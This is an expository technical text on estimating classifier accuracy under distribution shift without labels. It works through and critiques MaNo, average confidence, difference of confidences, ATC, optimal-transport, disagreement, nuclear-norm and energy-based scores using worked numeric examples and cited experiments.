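In their paper on MaNo, an accuracy score computed from logits, Xie and colleagues argue that the softmax itself accumulates errors when a network is poorly calibrated. They support this with a theorem and a series expansion.

The theorem, their Proposition 3.1, concerns the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the network's probabilities $s$ are from the right ones $p$. It is zero only when they are equal:

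$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)=\sum_k p_k\ln\frac{p_k}{s_k}.$$

Let $\varepsilon_+$ be the vector whose $k$-th entry is the largest logit error minus the error on class $k$. Then

$$0\le \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)\le \varepsilon_+^{T}p=\sum_k p_k\bigl(\max_l\varepsilon_l-\varepsilon_k\bigr).$$

The proof is short. Substituting the softmax formulas into the definition gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,s)=\ln\sum_j p_j e^{\varepsilon_j}-\sum_k p_k\varepsilon_k.$$

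The first sum is an average of the values $e^{\varepsilon_j}$, so it can't exceed the largest of them, and its logarithm can't exceed $\max_l\varepsilon_l$.

In the opening example the errors are 0, 3 and 0, so $\varepsilon_+=(3,0,3)$. The bound is $3\times(0.665+0.090)=2.27$ and the divergence is 1.00, so the proposition holds, but the bound is more than twice the divergence. The bound is much looser for small errors. With an error of 0.1 instead of 3, it is 0.076, about eighty times the divergence of 0.0009, because the divergence shrinks with the square of a small error while the bound shrinks in proportion to the error itself.

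The looseness matters less than the sign. Xie and colleagues note that the entries of $\varepsilon_+$ are never negative and take this to mean that the network overestimates every class and is overconfident. But the entries can't be negative for any network, because each is a maximum minus one of the values that it is the maximum of. Compare a network that doubles the true logits with one that halves them, remembering that the right confidence is 0.67:

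| Network's logits | Errors | $\varepsilon_+$ | Confidence | Divergence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 2, 0 | 2, 1, 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | −1, −0.5, 0 | 1, 0.5, 0 | 0.51 | 0.06 | 0.79 |

The bound is larger for the underconfident network, even though that network's probabilities are closer to the right ones. So the bound doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, and ranking two networks by it can put them in the wrong order.

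If the bound is close to zero on every input, AC must be close to the accuracy, because by Pinsker's inequality the confidence can't differ from the chance of being correct by more than $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. In the opening example, the divergence of 1.00 allows a difference of up to 0.71, and the actual difference is 0.62. The bound of 2.27 would allow 1.06, which is no restriction because two probabilities can't differ by more than 1.

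The word "accumulates" comes from the series expansion. With $q$ for the true logit,

$$e^{q+\varepsilon}\approx 1+(q+\varepsilon)+\frac{(q+\varepsilon)^2}{2}+\dots$$

Every term after the first contains both the true logit and the error, so the argument that each further term adds more error is incomplete. The complete series equals $e^{q}e^{\varepsilon}$, in which the error is a single factor. Stopping after the squared term lowers the misplaced confidence in the opening example from 0.87 to 0.68, but with no error it also lowers the first class's probability from the correct 0.67 to 0.59. In this example, the shortened series flattens the probabilities whether the logits are right or wrong, so the argument is a heuristic for when flatter probabilities might work better.

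The experiments partly support the heuristic. Xie and colleagues found that a small ResNet was poorly calibrated on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, and well calibrated on Office-Home. Their score correlated better with accuracy when they kept fewer terms on PACS and more terms on Office-Home. But mean confidence didn't follow this pattern. When they replaced the softmax with their own normalization, the $R^2$ for mean confidence fell from 0.594 to 0.574 on PACS and rose from 0.795 to 0.829 on Office-Home. If the exponential were the main problem with mean confidence, PACS should have shown the larger gain.

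They also accept that no normalization can fix a network that is confident and mostly wrong. Their example is a network trained on the Latin alphabet that is given the Cyrillic letter В, which stands for a V sound. The letter looks exactly like a Latin B, so the logits already favor B before normalization, and the network predicts B with high probability.

### Which current image classifiers are overconfident

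The rule that neural networks are overconfident is partly out of date for image classifiers. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three established architectures (ResNet, Vision Transformer and Swin) with three newer ones (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) that had more pretraining and stronger regularisation. The newer models were underconfident on unshifted ImageNet photographs. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for the Vision Transformer. Since the bias of AC can't exceed the ECE, AC could underestimate ConvNeXt's accuracy by up to about nine points. These results reverse a 2021 finding by Minderer and colleagues that accuracy and calibration were improving together.

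Shift generally raised confidence relative to accuracy in both groups, as in the two-class model above, which made the older architectures more overconfident and the newer ones less underconfident. On ImageNet-V2, a set of newly collected photographs, ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older models and fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer ones. Under severe shift some newer models became slightly overconfident, but ConvNeXt remained underconfident, so AC would still underestimate its accuracy. "Newer" is relative, since ConvNeXt dates from 2022. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of architecture, pretraining and regularisation.

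The pattern also did not hold in medicine. On four sets of images, including X-rays and ultrasound, Hekler and colleagues found that convolutional networks (ResNet and ConvNeXt) were better calibrated than transformers, regardless of generation.

Pretraining seems to help more generally. Roschewitz and colleagues compared classifiers trained from scratch with classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on broad collections of images. The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated on both source and shifted data, and after a further test the researchers attributed this to pretraining rather than model size. However, their calibration measures don't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, so they don't show whether AC would be too high or too low.

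Pretrained models can still be overconfident. *Beyond Accuracy (2026)* tested 16 pretrained encoders for satellite images under artificial corruptions, training only a small classifier on top of each. Replacing the usual linear classifier with a Gaussian process, which takes its own uncertainty into account, roughly halved the signed calibration error under severe corruption. The Gaussian process had comparable accuracy but worse calibration on clean images. Because the study didn't fine-tune the encoders, its results don't necessarily contradict those for fine-tuned models.

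The opposite error, underconfidence, appears when people use CLIP or SigLIP, two models trained on captioned images, without further training. These models classify an image by comparing it with a text description of each class. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation (2026)* reports that the raw similarities give nearly uniform probabilities, while an ordinary classifier typically becomes somewhat overconfident under shift. For example, if the best of ten classes has a similarity of 0.3 and the others each have 0.2, the softmax gives the best class a confidence of only 0.11. AC would then be about 11% even if the model were always right.

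## What each confidence-based estimator does with a confident error

AC counts a wrong prediction with confidence 0.95 as 0.95 of a correct one. Other estimators treat such a prediction differently, but each must give the same estimate for case A (accuracy 54%) and case B (75.5%) of the running example. The estimators make different assumptions about the shift, so they differ in which case they estimate more accurately.

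### Difference of confidences

If a classifier is overconfident on source data, the labels there show by how much. The difference of confidences (DoC), proposed by Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, uses this information. In its simplest form, it subtracts the fall in mean confidence from the source accuracy:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{DoC}}=\mathrm{acc}_S-(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T),$$

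where $S$ stands for source and $T$ for target. (Anyone who implements this from a later paper should check the signs. *Test-Time Adaptation Induces Stronger Accuracy and Agreement-on-the-Line* (2023) has them right, but Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, print a version for the error rate in which a fall in confidence lowers the estimated error.)

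In the running example, the source accuracy and source AC are both 0.80 and the target AC is 0.755, so DoC is 0.755. It equals the target AC because the classifier is calibrated on the source data, so DoC makes no correction. DoC is exact in case B and 21.5 points too high in case A.

In general, DoC equals the target AC minus the source's signed gap, so its error is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{DoC}}-\mathrm{acc}_T=\text{gap}_T-\text{gap}_S.$$

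AC is accurate only if the gap on the target data is zero, while DoC needs only the same gap on the target as on the source. If the classifier made the same predictions with confidences of 0.99, 0.79 and 0.54 instead of 0.95, 0.75 and 0.50, AC would be 0.84 on the source and 0.795 on the target, and DoC would still be 0.755. In case B, AC would be four points too high and DoC would be exact. In case A, DoC would remove the four-point gap that existed before the shift but would still be too high by the 21.5 points the shift added.

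DoC does worse than AC if the source gap has the opposite sign to the target gap or is more than twice as large. This could happen with the newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues tested, which were underconfident on source data and often less underconfident after a shift. If the gap were −8 points on source data and −2 on target data, AC would be two points too low and DoC six points too high.

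### Learning how fast accuracy falls

The simple version of DoC assumes that accuracy falls by one point for every point of mean confidence lost. Guillory and colleagues' main version estimates this rate from artificial shifts. They alter labelled images, for instance by adding noise, and record how far mean confidence and accuracy fall on each altered set. They then fit a straight line that predicts the fall in accuracy from the fall in confidence. For a new target dataset, the estimate is

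$$\mathrm{acc}_S-\bigl[\alpha+\beta\,(\mathrm{AC}_S-\mathrm{AC}_T)\bigr],$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the intercept and slope of the line.

The slope is often above 1 because AC falls less than accuracy does. By the bias identity, the right slope is $1/(s_c-s_w)$ if the mean confidences on correct and wrong predictions stay fixed. On the running example's source data, $s_c-s_w$ is 0.1875, so the slope is 5.3. Mean confidence falls by 4.5 points, so a line with this slope and no intercept would predict a 24-point fall in accuracy and give an estimate of 0.56. This estimate is two points too high in case A and 19.5 points too low in case B. The regression works if accuracy falls by the same amount per point of lost confidence on the target data as it did on the altered copies.

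Guillory and colleagues tested this with 12 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They fitted the lines on artificial corruptions and then estimated accuracy under natural shifts, including newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions. The mean absolute error was 9.2 points for AC, 7.2 for simple DoC and 5.0 for DoC with regression. Assuming that accuracy hadn't changed gave an error of 23 points.

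Regressions on other measures of shift did well only on artificial data. One used the Fréchet distance, which compares the distributions of a network's internal features on two datasets. It matched DoC on new kinds of corruption, where both had an error of 3.9 points, but did worse than plain AC on the natural shifts. A good result on artificial corruptions is therefore weak evidence that a regression will work on real data.

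DoC did worse than AC on two of the eight artificial shifts, both kinds of blur. It also brought no improvement for a network trained on heavily altered images, perhaps because the corruptions used to fit the regression affected that network unusually little. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because a classifier got them wrong, DoC's error was 38.9 points, compared with 47.6 for AC. Fitting the regression on natural shifts instead reduced DoC's error to 29.3 points.

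### Average thresholded confidence

Average thresholded confidence (ATC), which Garg and colleagues introduced, turns each confidence into a zero or a one. It takes three steps:

1. Measure the classifier's error rate on labelled source data.
2. Find a threshold $t$ such that the fraction of source predictions with confidence below $t$ equals that error rate.
3. Take the fraction of target predictions with confidence of at least $t$ as the estimated accuracy.

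As a formula,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{ATC}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{1}[s_i\ge t],$$

where $s_i$ is the confidence of target prediction $i$ and $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

In the running example, the source error rate is 20%, and 20% of the source predictions have confidence 0.50. The threshold can therefore lie anywhere between 0.50 and 0.75. On the target data, 70% of the predictions are above it, so the ATC estimate of accuracy is 0.70. This is 16 points too high in case A and 5.5 points too low in case B.

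ATC goes wrong in two ways. It counts every wrong prediction above the threshold as a success and every correct one below it as a failure, so its error is

$$\frac{(\text{wrong above }t)-(\text{correct below }t)}{n}.$$

The choice of threshold makes the two numbers equal on the source data:

| | Wrong, above the threshold | Correct, below the threshold | Error of ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 100 | 100 | 0 |
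| Target, case A | 250 | 90 | +16 points |
| Target, case B | 95 | 150 | −5.5 points |

ATC assumes that the share of predictions above its threshold still equals accuracy on the target data. It doesn't require calibration, even on the source. If the classifier had reported 0.99, 0.79 and 0.54, the threshold would have moved up with the confidences and the ATC estimate would still be 0.70. Overconfidence does no harm as long as it affects source and target predictions alike and leaves their order unchanged. Additional errors above the threshold do cause harm. Each one inflates the ATC estimate slightly more than the AC estimate, because ATC counts a wrong prediction at 0.95 as a full success, while AC counts it as 0.95 of one.

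### Why the better estimator depends on the shift

ATC is still closer than AC in case A because it falls more for the same change in the outputs. Compared with the source, the target has 100 fewer predictions with confidence 0.95 and 100 more with confidence 0.50. Each of these changes lowers AC's total by 0.45 and ATC's by 1, so AC falls by 4.5 points and ATC by 10. Accuracy falls by 26 points in case A, so both estimates fall too little. In case B, accuracy falls by 4.5 points, as AC does, and ATC falls too much.

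| Estimator | Estimate | Error in case A | Error in case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC | 0.755 | +21.5 points | 0 |
| DoC, no regression | 0.755 | +21.5 points | 0 |
| ATC | 0.70 | +16 points | −5.5 points |

ATC is closer if the true accuracy is below 0.7275, the midpoint between the two estimates, which is when AC's signed gap on the target data is more than 2.75 points. AC and DoC are therefore better here if the classifier stays calibrated after the shift, while ATC is better if the classifier becomes clearly overconfident, though it may still be far off. We can't tell from source labels which of these has happened.

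ATC doesn't always change more than AC. If the 100 predictions had moved from 0.95 to 0.75 instead, none would have crossed the threshold and ATC would have stayed at 0.80. AC would have fallen to 0.78, which would be right for a calibrated classifier.

Garg and colleagues also prove that ATC is consistent in a simple model of a shift that destroys calibration. Each input has one feature that fully determines its label and another that usually agrees with the label. A classifier that relies partly on the second feature makes errors only where the two features disagree. Suppose it gets 40% of those inputs wrong, and only the least confident 40% of them fall below ATC's threshold. If inputs with disagreeing features make up 20% of the source data, both the error rate and the fraction below the threshold are 8%. If their share rises to 50% in the target data, both become 20%, so ATC is still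 right. But the proof requires the first feature to keep its distribution within each class. If its range shrinks towards the boundary between the classes, ATC can overestimate accuracy.

No method can work for every kind of shift. Garg and colleagues show this with a pair of shifts that produce the same target inputs but different accuracies. In a simpler version, there are two equally common classes and two kinds of input. In the first class, 90% of inputs are of kind 1, and in the second, 60% are of kind 2. The classifier predicts the class from the kind, so its source accuracy is 75%. On the target data, 80% of inputs are of kind 1. Accuracy would be about 72.5% under covariate shift and 84% under label shift. Knowing the source distribution and the target inputs perfectly isn't enough to determine which figure is right.

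Some later variants change the score or the number of fitted parameters. Garg and colleagues often got better results by replacing confidence with negative entropy, $\sum_j p_j\log p_j$, which also depends on the probabilities of the classes the network didn't choose. Probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 give the same confidence as 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, but the second set has higher entropy, so its score is more likely to fall below the threshold.

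Li and colleagues object that DoC and ATC apply the same correction to every class. Classifiers trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict common classes and underconfident when they predict rare ones. Suppose confidence minus accuracy is +5 points on the 80% of source predictions that are of common classes and −20 points on the rest. The overall gap is zero, so DoC makes no correction. If half the target predictions are of rare classes and both gaps stay the same, DoC's accuracy estimate is 7.5 points too low. Li and colleagues fit separate parameters for each class to avoid this, which requires enough labelled source examples of each rare class.

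### Confidence optimal transport

A classifier that has gone badly wrong under a shift often predicts some classes far too frequently. AC, DoC and ATC ignore which classes the classifier predicts. *Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) proposes confidence optimal transport (COT), which uses the predicted classes and assumes that each class is as common in the target data as in the source data.

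COT assigns one class to every target input, subject to the condition that each class gets the same share of inputs as it has among the source labels. Giving class $j$ to input $i$ costs $1-p_{ij}$, and COT picks the assignment with the lowest total cost. The mean cost is the estimated error rate, so

$$\widehat{\mathrm{acc}}_{\mathrm{COT}}=\max_{a}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}p_{i,a(i)},$$

where $a(i)$ is the class given to input $i$ and the maximum runs over all assignments with the right shares. Without that condition, the best assignment would give every input its predicted class and the result would be AC. COT can therefore never be higher than AC.

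To apply COT to the running example, we need the classes as well as the confidences, so suppose there are four equally common classes. If the classifier predicts each of them for 250 target inputs, COT equals AC at 0.755. Now suppose it predicts the first class for 350 inputs and the second for 150. COT has to move 100 inputs from the first class to the second. If the inputs that lose the least probability when moved have probability 0.50 for the first class and 0.30 for the second, each move loses 0.20 and the estimate falls to 0.735. That is still 19.5 points too high in case A, and it is two points too low in case B.

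COT helps most when the classifier's predictions collapse. If a classifier puts every target input in the same one of the four classes with confidence 0.90, and the classes are equally common, AC is 0.90 but the accuracy is 0.25. COT leaves a quarter of the inputs in that class and moves the rest to the other three classes, which have probability 0.033 each. Its estimate is $0.25\times0.90+0.75\times0.033=0.25$, which equals the accuracy.

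Lu and colleagues call the difference between the predicted and true class proportions the pseudo-label shift. If the assumption about class proportions holds, COT's estimated error rate is at least half the pseudo-label shift, however overconfident the classifier is. By the triangle inequality, the shift is at most the distance from the predicted classes to the softmax outputs, which is AC's error estimate, plus the distance from the softmax outputs to the true class proportions, which is COT's. AC's error estimate is never larger than COT's, so the sum is at most twice COT's estimate.

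However, a classifier can predict every class in the right proportion and still misclassify individual inputs, and COT then has no more protection than AC. COT is also wrong if the class proportions have changed, because it counts the change as classifier error. The specialist skin clinic, with its higher proportion of melanomas, would be a poor place to use it.

Lu and colleagues also tested COTT, a version with a threshold. It sets the threshold on the assignment costs so that the fraction of source inputs above it equals the source error rate, then counts the target inputs above it as errors. Computing the assignment takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so they split large datasets into batches of up to 10,000, which take about ten seconds each.

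### Disagreement between two networks

In *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021) estimate error without using confidences. They train the same network twice on the same data with different random seeds, then estimate either network's error rate as the fraction of unlabelled inputs on which the two predict different classes.

Two networks that each have an error rate of 10% could disagree on anything from 0% of inputs, if they make identical mistakes, to 20%, if they never err on the same input, so their disagreement rate need not match their error rate. Jiang and colleagues explain the match by the calibration of an ensemble rather than of a single network. The ensemble is made by training the network very many times and letting each run vote. It is calibrated in the required sense if, among inputs where a fraction $q$ of the runs vote for a class,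 a fraction $q$ belong to that class.

When 80% of runs vote for the first of two classes on an input, two random runs disagree with probability $2\times0.8\times0.2=0.32$. If the ensemble is calibrated, 80% of such inputs belong to the first class, where a random run is wrong 20% of the time, and the rest belong to the second, where it is wrong 80% of the time. The error rate is therefore also $0.8\times0.2+0.2\times0.8=0.32$. If only 60% of these inputs belonged to the first class, the error rate would be 0.44, but the runs would still disagree 32% of the time.

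Overconfidence therefore distorts the disagreement estimate through errors that the runs share. In an extreme case, the network trained on the Latin alphabet, every run would probably read the Cyrillic В as a B, so the disagreement would be near zero and the error rate near 100%.

To apply the method to the running example, treat the three confidence values as the shares of runs that vote for the leading class, and suppose that all other votes go to one rival, which is right whenever the leading class is wrong. Two runs then disagree on 30% of the target inputs, which gives an estimated accuracy of 0.70. In case B, this is exactly the average accuracy of a single run. In case A, a single run has an average accuracy of 0.59, so the estimate is 11 points too high. (The accuracies of 0.755 and 0.54 from before now belong to the majority vote.)

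On unshifted data, disagreement between networks is close to their error rate. For networks trained on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images in different orders, Jiang and colleagues found an average error rate of 33.5% and an average disagreement of 30.2%. They also tested shifts between the four image styles in PACS. With pretrained networks, disagreement was close to the error rate except when the shift was from photographs to cartoons, from photographs to sketches or from sketches to photographs.

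Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, object that the explanation is circular in practice. The ensemble has to be calibrated on the target data, and checking this requires the labels that the method is supposed to make unnecessary. They found that ensembles become less calibrated as their members disagree more, even without a shift, which undermines the assumption that calibration carries over from the source data. The condition therefore tends to fail on the datasets where a warning would be most useful. They also show that the theory applies to any model that outputs probabilities, not only to ensembles, so the required condition is much like the one that AC needs. Jiang and colleagues accept that verifying the condition would take labelled test data.

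### How the estimators compare in experiments

Garg and colleagues reported that ATC was two to four times as accurate as earlier methods. On natural shifts of ImageNet, ATC with negative entropy had an error of 0.8 points, against 6.0 for AC, 5.8 for simple DoC and 6.2 for disagreement. ATC did much worse on the BREEDS benchmark, where the target data contain new subtypes of familiar classes, such as huskies when the only dogs in the training data were golden retrievers. On one BREEDS dataset of living things, a regression fitted on familiar subtypes reduced DoC's error from 24.4 points to 13.3. ATC without regression had an error of 10.2 points, which is still too large for most purposes.

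Lu and colleagues later compared all of these methods. The table gives mean absolute errors in percentage points for some of their datasets. In both papers, these figures come from classifiers calibrated on source data by temperature scaling.

| Target data | AC | DoC, no regression | ATC, entropy | Disagreement | COT | COTT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, artificial corruptions | 9.1 | 8.5 | 3.4 | 8.8 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
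| ImageNet, natural shifts | 8.5 | 7.4 | 2.6 | 5.6 | 3.9 | 2.4 |
| Non-living objects, new subtypes | 31.4 | 30.5 | 16.6 | 23.4 | 17.8 | 10.5 |
| Tissue slides | 9.4 | 9.4 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 7.3 | 5.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 | 17.0 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Online comments | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 8.7 | 1.2 | 4.7 |

COTT does best on the first three rows, where AC does poorly, but its error on the online comments is three times AC's. Lu and colleagues attribute this to a change in the class proportions, which COTT wrongly counts as classification errors. ATC's error on ImageNet is about three times what Garg and colleagues found, though the two groups used different networks.

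Each of these papers promotes one of the methods it compares. In *ALSA*, Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues (2025) also promote their own estimator, which is based on logits, but they had no obvious stake in how the older methods ranked against each other. On CIFAR-10 with artificial corruptions, they found errors of 2.3 points for ATC, 3.2 for COT, 6.4 for DoC and 6.6 for AC. When only the mix of subgroups changed, ATC came last of the four. Its error on one set of Amazon reviews was 5.9 points, against 2.2 for DoC, 3.4 for COT and 3.7 for AC, and on a set of bird photographs it was 1.6, against 0.8 for AC and DoC.

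These results fit the running example if we take AC's error as a sign of how well calibration survived the shift. Liu and colleagues found that ATC beat AC on four CIFAR datasets where AC's error was between 4.8 and 9.5 points, and lost on three subgroup shifts where AC's error was at most 4.2. But this isn't a reliable rule, since Lu and colleagues found that ATC beat AC on Amazon reviews even though AC's error was only 2.6 points.

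Kivimäki and colleagues compared AC with more complex estimators on synthetic data under covariate shift, using binary classifiers. AC did best in many cases, but the ranking varied a lot from case to case. The errors of AC and the other confidence-based estimators often rose almost linearly with the calibration error. Two of the four authors work at NannyML, a model-monitoring company, and the paper argues for wider use of AC, so this comparison isn't neutral either.

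## Scores built from the whole prediction matrix, and replacing softmax

AC, DoC and ATC use only the confidence in the predicted class for each input. Several other methods use the softmax probabilities of all the classes. They work from the prediction matrix $P$, which has a row for each of the $n$ target inputs and a column for each of the $c$ classes. Most of these methods produce scores rather than accuracies. These scores can't distinguish case A of the running example from case B any better than AC can, but they are useful if they follow accuracy more closely than mean confidence does across many datasets.

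### Mean entropy

The entropy of a row, $-\sum_j p_j\ln p_j$, is zero when the network puts all the probability on one class and $\ln c$ when it gives all $c$ classes equal probability. Averaging it over the target inputs gives a score that should rise as accuracy falls.

Entropy does little about confident errors. A four-class prediction with probabilities 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.17, out of a possible 1.39, whether or not it is right. Deng, Suh and colleagues (2023), in *Confidence and Dispersity Speak*, found that entropy correlated with accuracy about as well as mean confidence did. Entropy had an average $R^2$ of 0.889 on corrupted ImageNet photographs and 0.684 on bird species, compared with 0.911 and 0.677 for mean confidence. So using every class probability doesn't help much if the score still treats each input separately.

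### The nuclear norm

Deng and colleagues added a second signal, dispersity, which measures how evenly the predictions spread over the classes. It responds to the same collapse of predictions as COT. For each of four networks, the evenness of the predicted classes alone had a rank correlation above 0.95 with accuracy on corrupted ImageNet photographs.

The nuclear norm combines confidence and dispersity. It is the sum of the singular values of $P$, which measure the size of the matrix along mutually perpendicular directions. If all the rows are identical, only one singular value is above zero. Dividing by the largest possible value gives

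$$\frac{\|P\|_*}{\sqrt{\min(n,c)\,n}}.$$

Here is how it behaves with four classes and a large number of inputs:

| Predictions | Mean confidence | Scaled nuclear norm |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence 0.90, spread evenly over the classes | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Confidence 0.90, always the same class | 0.90 | 0.45 |
| Probability 0.25 for every class | 0.25 | 0.25 |

In the first two rows, the other three classes share the remaining probability equally. The nuclear norm halves when the predictions collapse into one class, while mean confidence doesn't change.

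The nuclear norm helped most where mean confidence did badly. For a ResNet-101 on bird species, $R^2$ was 0.303 for mean confidence, 0.351 for ATC and 0.987 for the nuclear norm. DoC scored 0.308, about the same as mean confidence. For any one network, DoC equals mean confidence plus a constant, so the two rank datasets in the same order.

Another of their experiments isolates the effect of dispersity. They took mean entropy and combined it with the entropy of the average prediction, which is high when the network uses all the classes:

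$$H\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i P_i\Bigr)-\frac1n\sum_i H(P_i).$$

On the bird data, the average rank correlation was 0.885 for mean entropy and 0.995 for this combination. The combination's second term is mean entropy, so the whole gain came from adding the first term.

Like COT, the nuclear norm cannot detect errors that keep the predictions evenly spread. If a network labeled every cat a dog and every dog a cat, two columns of $P$ would swap places and the singular values would stay the same.

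It also penalises a classifier for finding few examples of a rare class, even when there are few to find. Suppose a classifier is always right and always fully confident. If half the moles it sees are malignant, its scaled nuclear norm is 1. If 1% are, the norm is

$$\frac{\sqrt{0.99}+\sqrt{0.01}}{\sqrt2}=0.77.$$

Deng and colleagues tested this with artificially unbalanced versions of ImageNet. The nuclear norm still worked when the rarest class was at least 0.4 times as common as the most common one. It became less accurate at ratios of 0.2 or below, where methods such as ATC were more stable. Deng and colleagues suggest comparing the predictions with the expected class frequencies instead of an even spread, which would need some knowledge of those frequencies.

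### The energy score

The energy score uses the size of the sum by which the softmax divides. An input's energy at temperature $T$ is

$$E(x)=-T\ln\sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

At $T=1$, the logits 6, 2 and 1 give an energy of −6.02, close to the negative of the largest logit. Large logits mean low energy, and networks tend to have higher energy on inputs they get wrong.

Peng, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *Energy-Based Automated Model Evaluation*, turn the energies into a score for the dataset, which they call meta-distribution energy (MDE). They apply a second softmax across the inputs rather than the classes and average its negative logarithm. This simplifies to

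$$\mathrm{MDE}=-\frac1n\sum_i\ln\frac{e^{E_i}}{\sum_k e^{E_k}}=\ln\sum_k e^{E_k}-\frac1n\sum_i E_i.$$

The right-hand side shows that MDE depends on how much the energies vary, not on their overall level. Four inputs with energy −6 have an MDE of 1.39. If two of them rise to −2, the MDE is 2.71, but if all four rise to −2, it is 1.39 again. A dataset on which every logit is small can therefore get the same score as one on which every logit is large. MDE also grows with the logarithm of the number of inputs, so scores should be compared only between datasets of the same size or after subtracting $\ln n$ from each.

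To convert scores into accuracies, Peng and colleagues fit a line on artificially corrupted datasets. On four naturally shifted datasets related to CIFAR-10, the mean absolute error was 1.8 points for MDE, 3.4 for the nuclear norm and 8.6 for mean confidence. Simply averaging the energies gave an error of 2.9 points, so most of the improvement over mean confidence didn't require the second softmax. On the text task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, the errors were 5.8 points for MDE and 16.1 for mean confidence.

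The theory behind the score is weaker than these results. Peng and colleagues compare MDE with log loss as the temperature $T$ tends to zero, but in their experiments $T=1$ worked best. They also suggest that the temperature corrects overconfidence, but a temperature of 1 leaves the logits unchanged, so it can't explain the gain.

When Xie and colleagues later tested MDE on other data, its average $R^2$ was 0.955 on corrupted CIFAR-10 images but only 0.045 on the image styles of PACS. MDE may depend on the target data resembling the corruptions researchers use to develop such scores.

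### MaNo's matrix norm

MaNo, the score that Xie and colleagues propose, has two parts: a way of turning logits into probabilities and a way of combining those probabilities. The second part is an $L_p$ norm with $p=4$:

$$S=\Bigl(\frac{1}{nc}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{c}P_{ij}^{\,4}\Bigr)^{1/4}.$$

The fourth power gives more weight to confident predictions. A probability of 0.9 adds 0.656 to the sum and a probability of 0.5 adds 0.063, so the first counts about ten times as much, compared with 1.8 times in AC.

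Xie and colleagues justify this with an assumption from semi-supervised learning, that the boundaries between classes run through regions with few inputs. An input far from every boundary should then be well inside its class. In the network's last layer, the size of a logit is proportional to the input's distance from that class's boundary, so large logits should indicate correct predictions. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that the assumption was meant for data without a shift, and that errors in the logits can undermine it.

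They also relate the score to Tsallis entropy, a family of uncertainty measures that includes ordinary entropy as a limiting case. For order 4, in the version they use,

$$H_4(p)=\frac{1}{12}\Bigl(1-\sum_j p_j^4\Bigr),$$

which is zero for a fully confident prediction. Substituting this into the score gives

$$S^4=\frac1c\Bigl(1-\frac{12}{n}\sum_i H_4(P_i)\Bigr).$$

So MaNo is a decreasing function of the mean Tsallis entropy. This identity holds for any probabilities, whether the predictions are right or wrong, so it shows only that MaNo measures the network's certainty. Only the experiments can support the separate claim that certainty correlates with accuracy.

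MaNo adds up the contributions of separate inputs, so like AC it does not detect collapse, and the first two rows of the nuclear-norm table would get the same value. The score is also not on the same scale as accuracy, because its highest possible value is $c^{-1/4}$, which is 0.61 for the seven classes of PACS and 0.18 for the thousand classes of ImageNet.

### Softrun, step by step

The other part of MaNo is a normalization called softrun, which replaces the softmax on some datasets. The motive is the argument that the exponential accumulates errors in the logits. The procedure is:

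1. Compute the ordinary softmax probabilities for the whole target dataset and then the criterion
$$\Phi=-\frac{1}{nc}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{c}\ln P_{ij}.$$
2. If $\Phi$ is above a threshold $\eta=5$, keep the softmax.
3. Otherwise, replace each $e^{q}$ in the softmax with $v(q)=1+q+q^2/2$, the first three terms of its series. Subtract the smallest of these values in each row from the others, and divide by the sum so that the row adds up to one.

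$\Phi$ is large when the network gives some classes tiny probabilities, so it measures confidence. Xie and colleagues take high confidence as a sign that the network is well calibrated on the data and that softmax is safe to use.

For the logits 6, 2 and 1, the three values of $v$ are 25, 5 and 2.5, so the first class gets $25/32.5=0.769$. Subtracting the smallest value from each leaves 22.5, 2.5 and 0, and the first class then gets 0.90. The table also shows the effect of doubling every logit, and of a softmax at temperature 2, which halves the logits first.

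| Confidence | Logits 6, 2, 1 | Logits 12, 4, 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.976 | 1.000 |
| Quadratic | 0.769 | 0.825 |
| Quadratic with subtraction | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| Softmax, temperature 2 | 0.82 | 0.976 |

For a single set of logits, the quadratic has much the same effect as a higher temperature. A softmax at temperature 1.5 would also give about 0.90 in the first column. But as the logits grow, the softmax confidence tends to 1 at any fixed temperature, while the quadratic with subtraction can't go above 0.92 for logits in these proportions. The quadratic depends mostly on the proportions and very little on the length of the logit vector, which training keeps increasing. This seems a better reason to try it than the accumulation of errors.

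The subtraction isn't necessary here. Xie and colleagues include it to avoid negative values, which longer versions of the series can produce. But

$$1+q+\frac{q^2}{2}=\frac{(q+1)^2+1}{2},$$

which is never below 0.5. The subtraction's actual effect in the example is to restore much of the confidence that the quadratic removed, from 0.769 to 0.90.

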